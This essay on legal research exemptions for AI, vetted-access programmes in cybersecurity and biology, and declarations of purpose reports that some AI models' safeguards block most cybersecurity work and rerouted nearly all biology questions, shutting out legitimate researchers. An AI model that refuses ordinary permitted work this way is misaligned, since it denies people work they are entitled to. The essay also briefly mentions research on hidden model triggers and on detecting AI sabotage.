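Registration makes researchers commit to a plan before they know the results. Leading medical journals have required this for clinical trials since 2005, partly so that a company whose drug fails can't pretend it was testing something else. Registration is hardest for exploratory researchers, who can't yet describe their project. Researchers who fear that rivals will read the register could instead file a hash of the plan and reveal the plan only if an authority asks.

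Expiry dates help when a project's purpose changes over time. If an exemption ends after two years unless the holder renews it, someone has to compare the project with its original description on a known date. A group that follows the same patients for ten years would have to renew four times.

Duties can also begin automatically on release, sale or a change of use, as they do when the AI Act's exemption for product development ends. An authority then has to prove only that the event happened. A small team may struggle to have its paperwork ready in time. A change of use inside a company may leave no trace unless the rule names a visible event, such as the first account opened for someone outside the research team.

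All these devices depend on records, and legislators can make claimants responsible for producing them. This is hard on honest claimants who lose their records. Suppose 1,000 projects claim an exemption, 50 of them falsely, and all 50 destroy their logs. If 2% of the honest projects lose their logs by accident, the authority will find 69 projects without logs, of which 19 are honest. A fairer rule would end the exemption when records are missing, but fine only those who destroyed them deliberately.

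### A redrafted research exemption

Suppose an AI law contains the following exemption, which resembles the AI Act's but also covers datasets:

> This law does not apply to AI models or datasets that a person develops and uses for the sole purpose of scientific research.

A redraft could exempt any project that meets these conditions:

1. The developer registers the project before starting, with a plan and an estimate of the computation it needs. Projects that need fewer than 10^21 operations do not have to register.
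2. Training uses no more than 10^24 operations.
3. Only people on the project's access list use the model, and nobody uses it or its output in a product or in the developer's other work.
4. The exemption lasts two years. The developer can renew it by filing a report on the results.
5. The exemption ends if the developer sells the model or dataset, gives an outsider access, or changes owner. Free publication to everyone at the same time does not end it, but anyone who puts the published material to use must follow the law in full.
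6. The developer keeps records of data, computation and access until five years after the project ends, and must prove that it met the conditions.

The numbers are only illustrative. One Nvidia H100 chip performs about 10^21 operations in a month of training, and 80 of them perform about 10^24 in a year.

| Actor | Original text | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| A university laboratory that studies hidden triggers in small models | Exempt | Exempt, with some paperwork |
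| A company whose unreleased model writes code for its engineers | Exempt in practice if it calls this research and nobody proves otherwise | Not exempt once the model's code enters the company's other work |
| A non-profit that publishes a free dataset | Unclear if it expects companies to use the data | Exempt, but companies that use the data are not |
| A start-up that begins in research and later sells | Unclear if it hoped to sell from the start | Exempt until its first sale or outside user |

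The redraft makes the most difference for the company, because an authority no longer has to show that faster engineering was one of the company's aims. It can instead compare the access list with the company's code records. The company could put all its engineers on the list, but it would still break the third condition when they used the model's code in a product.

It could still apply what it learned to its commercial models, and no log would necessarily show where the idea came from.

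The redraft also removes the exemption from some company research that legislators would probably want to encourage. For example, a safety team might train a small model to detect sabotage by other AI systems, then try it on the company's real traffic. This counts as using the model in the company's other work, so the team would lose the exemption.

The start-up gains a clear rule, because its first invoice or outside account shows when the exemption ended. Its founders also no longer have to deny any hope of making money. In return, they can't let a friendly customer try the model until they are ready to follow the full law.

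The non-profit can publish its dataset without guessing who will use it. It would lose the exemption if it secretly agreed to give one company early access, but a company could still pay for the whole dataset and wait for its publication. Keeping records for years may be a burden for a non-profit made up of a few volunteers.

The cap barely affects the small university laboratory, but a larger scientific project could lose its exemption. Suppose several universities use 500 H100s for a year to train a model that predicts protein structures. This takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, six times the cap. Legislators could let independent reviewers raise the cap for a project if its research plan justifies it, much as the judges in the whaling case compared the catch with Japan's scientific aims. This would bring back the need to assess purpose, but only for a few large projects.

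The redraft also exempts some people it shouldn't. Someone who trains a small model at home to make intimate images of a neighbour could meet every condition. The law's outright bans would therefore have to apply to exempt projects too.

### Vetted access in cybersecurity and biology

AI companies face a similar problem when a user asks for help breaking into a server, because an attacker can claim to be testing it for its owner. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the company's generally available models block most cybersecurity work for this reason. Security professionals can apply for access with fewer restrictions.

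According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the requirements increase with the level of access. A red team is a group that simulates attacks to find weaknesses.

| Level | Who can apply | Main evidence | User limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Government photo ID, business details for organisations, and a description of the work | None by default |
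| Red Team Access | Organisations | The above, plus proof of expertise such as certifications, accreditation or credit for finding software flaws | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Organisations that test critical systems such as power grids | Authority to test those systems, and a detailed review with the US government | 25 |

By default, approved organisations can use the models only on their own code and systems, and they need separate approval for each service they offer to clients. In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over a system has approved each test in advance. Consent is a good substitute for purpose because it separates a lawful test from a break-in and usually leaves a written record.

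OpenAI has similar programmes for biology. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a verifiable identity and affiliation, and a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. The company also restricts GPT-Rosalind, its family of models for life sciences. According to *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, eligible organisations with business agreements and academic laboratories at US universities can apply. Approved users may not build customer-facing products with it. According to *Request access*, an organisation should also name a person responsible for safety, provide ways to report misconduct, and do research with a clear public benefit.

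So both companies still ask about purpose, but they use a person's identity and institution to decide how far to believe the answer. Anthropic also forbids "any request with stated malicious intent" at every level of its cybersecurity programme, but this rule only stops people who disclose that intent.

An institution's reputation doesn't guarantee that everyone who works there has good intentions. In 2010 the US Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins died before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence. But someone with his job would probably have passed an identity check.

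*Know Your Scientist* (2026) takes a related point from banking, that identity checks at the start can't detect gradual misuse, and monitoring can't identify a culprit if nobody has verified who the users are. Anthropic combines identity checks with monitoring. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* requires the company, by default, to keep data from its Mythos models for 30 days for safety monitoring. This helps detect misuse, but customers have to trust Anthropic with sensitive work.

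### Who gets left out

Biologists have had the clearest grounds for complaint. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it rerouted almost all biology questions to a less capable model. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* describes a swift backlash from AI researchers over this. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut rerouted biology requests by about 85% in tests. The company acknowledged that the original restrictions would frustrate legitimate users and that the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development.

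Anthropic argues in its defence that attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research. Even an honest request can look alarming, as scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, gives the example of tools that guide vaccine development but could also help to design more harmful viruses. OpenAI acknowledges the same trade-off in its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which says that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

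AppSec Santa (2026), a security newsletter, describes a researcher whom Anthropic's system blocked in the morning and approved three hours later. It suggests that published work tied to a known organisation may make approval easier. This is one person's experience, but the suggestion is consistent with Anthropic's requirements for red teams. A testing firm without a recognised credential must have been registered for at least a year and employ at least two certified testers, so a new company started by two skilled hackers might not qualify. Individuals can apply only for the lowest level.

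Eligibility can also depend on an applicant's location and customers. According to an October version of Anthropic's page, an applicant may be refused because of its legal environment or because it mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. GPT-Rosalind was at first available only to qualified business customers in the United States, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*. A good university laboratory in Nairobi would have been ineligible even if it had the same purpose as one in Boston.

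How many honest applicants it is acceptable to turn away depends on the harm an attacker could do. Suppose 100,000 honest biologists and ten attackers apply, and the company rejects 20% of the biologists and 90% of the attackers. It shuts out 20,000 biologists and lets in one attacker. This might be worthwhile if an attacker could start a pandemic, but not if the exemption only saves researchers some paperwork.

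Even a fact about identity is useful only if someone can check it in time. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. ERP Today's *Anthropic’s Ban Lift and Claude Science Launch Test the New Rules* reports that the company cut off all users because it could not reliably verify nationality in real time. The government later lifted the restrictions.

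### Why keep the declaration?

These programmes show the general problems with proxies. They favour established institutions and can miss the harm a rule was meant to prevent, as when a trusted employee turns out to be an attacker. People also adapt to whatever the authority measures, as Nvidia did when it designed chips to fit within export limits.

But a legislator can use proxies to decide who gets an exemption and when it ends, and still require a declaration.

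A declaration helps honest people follow the rule. An engineer who sees "research only" on a dataset knows to ask before using it in a product, and can point to the label if a manager objects. A declaration also makes dishonest people state a purpose that an investigator can later compare with what they did, as officials could with the race researchers' application for children's data.

A false declaration can also be easier to punish than the conduct it conceals. In the United States, knowingly making a materially false statement to a federal agency is punishable by up to five years in prison. Prosecutors who catch a chip buyer lying on a government form don't have to prove that the chips helped to build a weapon. The AI Act similarly allows fines of up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover for giving authorities misleading information in reply to a request. These penalties don't apply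 to a developer that privately classifies its model as research, because it has not yet told an authority anything. This is another reason to require registration.

Private contracts can work the same way. Under OpenAI's terms for cybersecurity access, a customer commits a material breach if it gives false information or fails to report that its answers have changed. OpenAI can then end the customer's access without showing that anyone launched an attack.

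A declaration is useful as evidence only if it is specific enough to be false. Almost nothing could contradict "We will improve AI for the benefit of society." On a good form, a laboratory would state how many chips the project will use, who will have accounts, where the data came from and what the researchers expect to publish. If it declares 20 chips and its logs show 2,000, an authority can demand an explanation without first proving a motive. Honest researchers need an easy way to update their answers, or they will give vague ones to protect themselves.

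### Where purpose has to stay

Some rules have to depend on purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has to permit chlorine for cleaning water and forbid it as a weapon. It treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless their holder intends them for permitted purposes, "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A stock of chlorine far larger than a waterworks could use would be suspicious whatever purpose its owner declared. For the most dangerous listed chemicals, the treaty adds a fixed limit of one tonne per country for uses such as research and medicine.

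Military AI is harder to handle this way. The same program, using the same amount of computation, can find people in drone footage to guide a rescue helicopter or a missile. The customer's identity is a poor guide to purpose, because defence ministries also run hospitals and civilian universities sometimes do weapons research. Governments also keep much of the other evidence secret, which is partly why they want the exemption.

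Legislators could require a named official to certify each exempt military system, and make the certificate expire after two years. Security-cleared inspectors who answer to parliament rather than the defence ministry could check how the armed forces use each system. Governments would probably resist these inspections most for intelligence systems, where the boundary between national security and ordinary policing is especially unclear.
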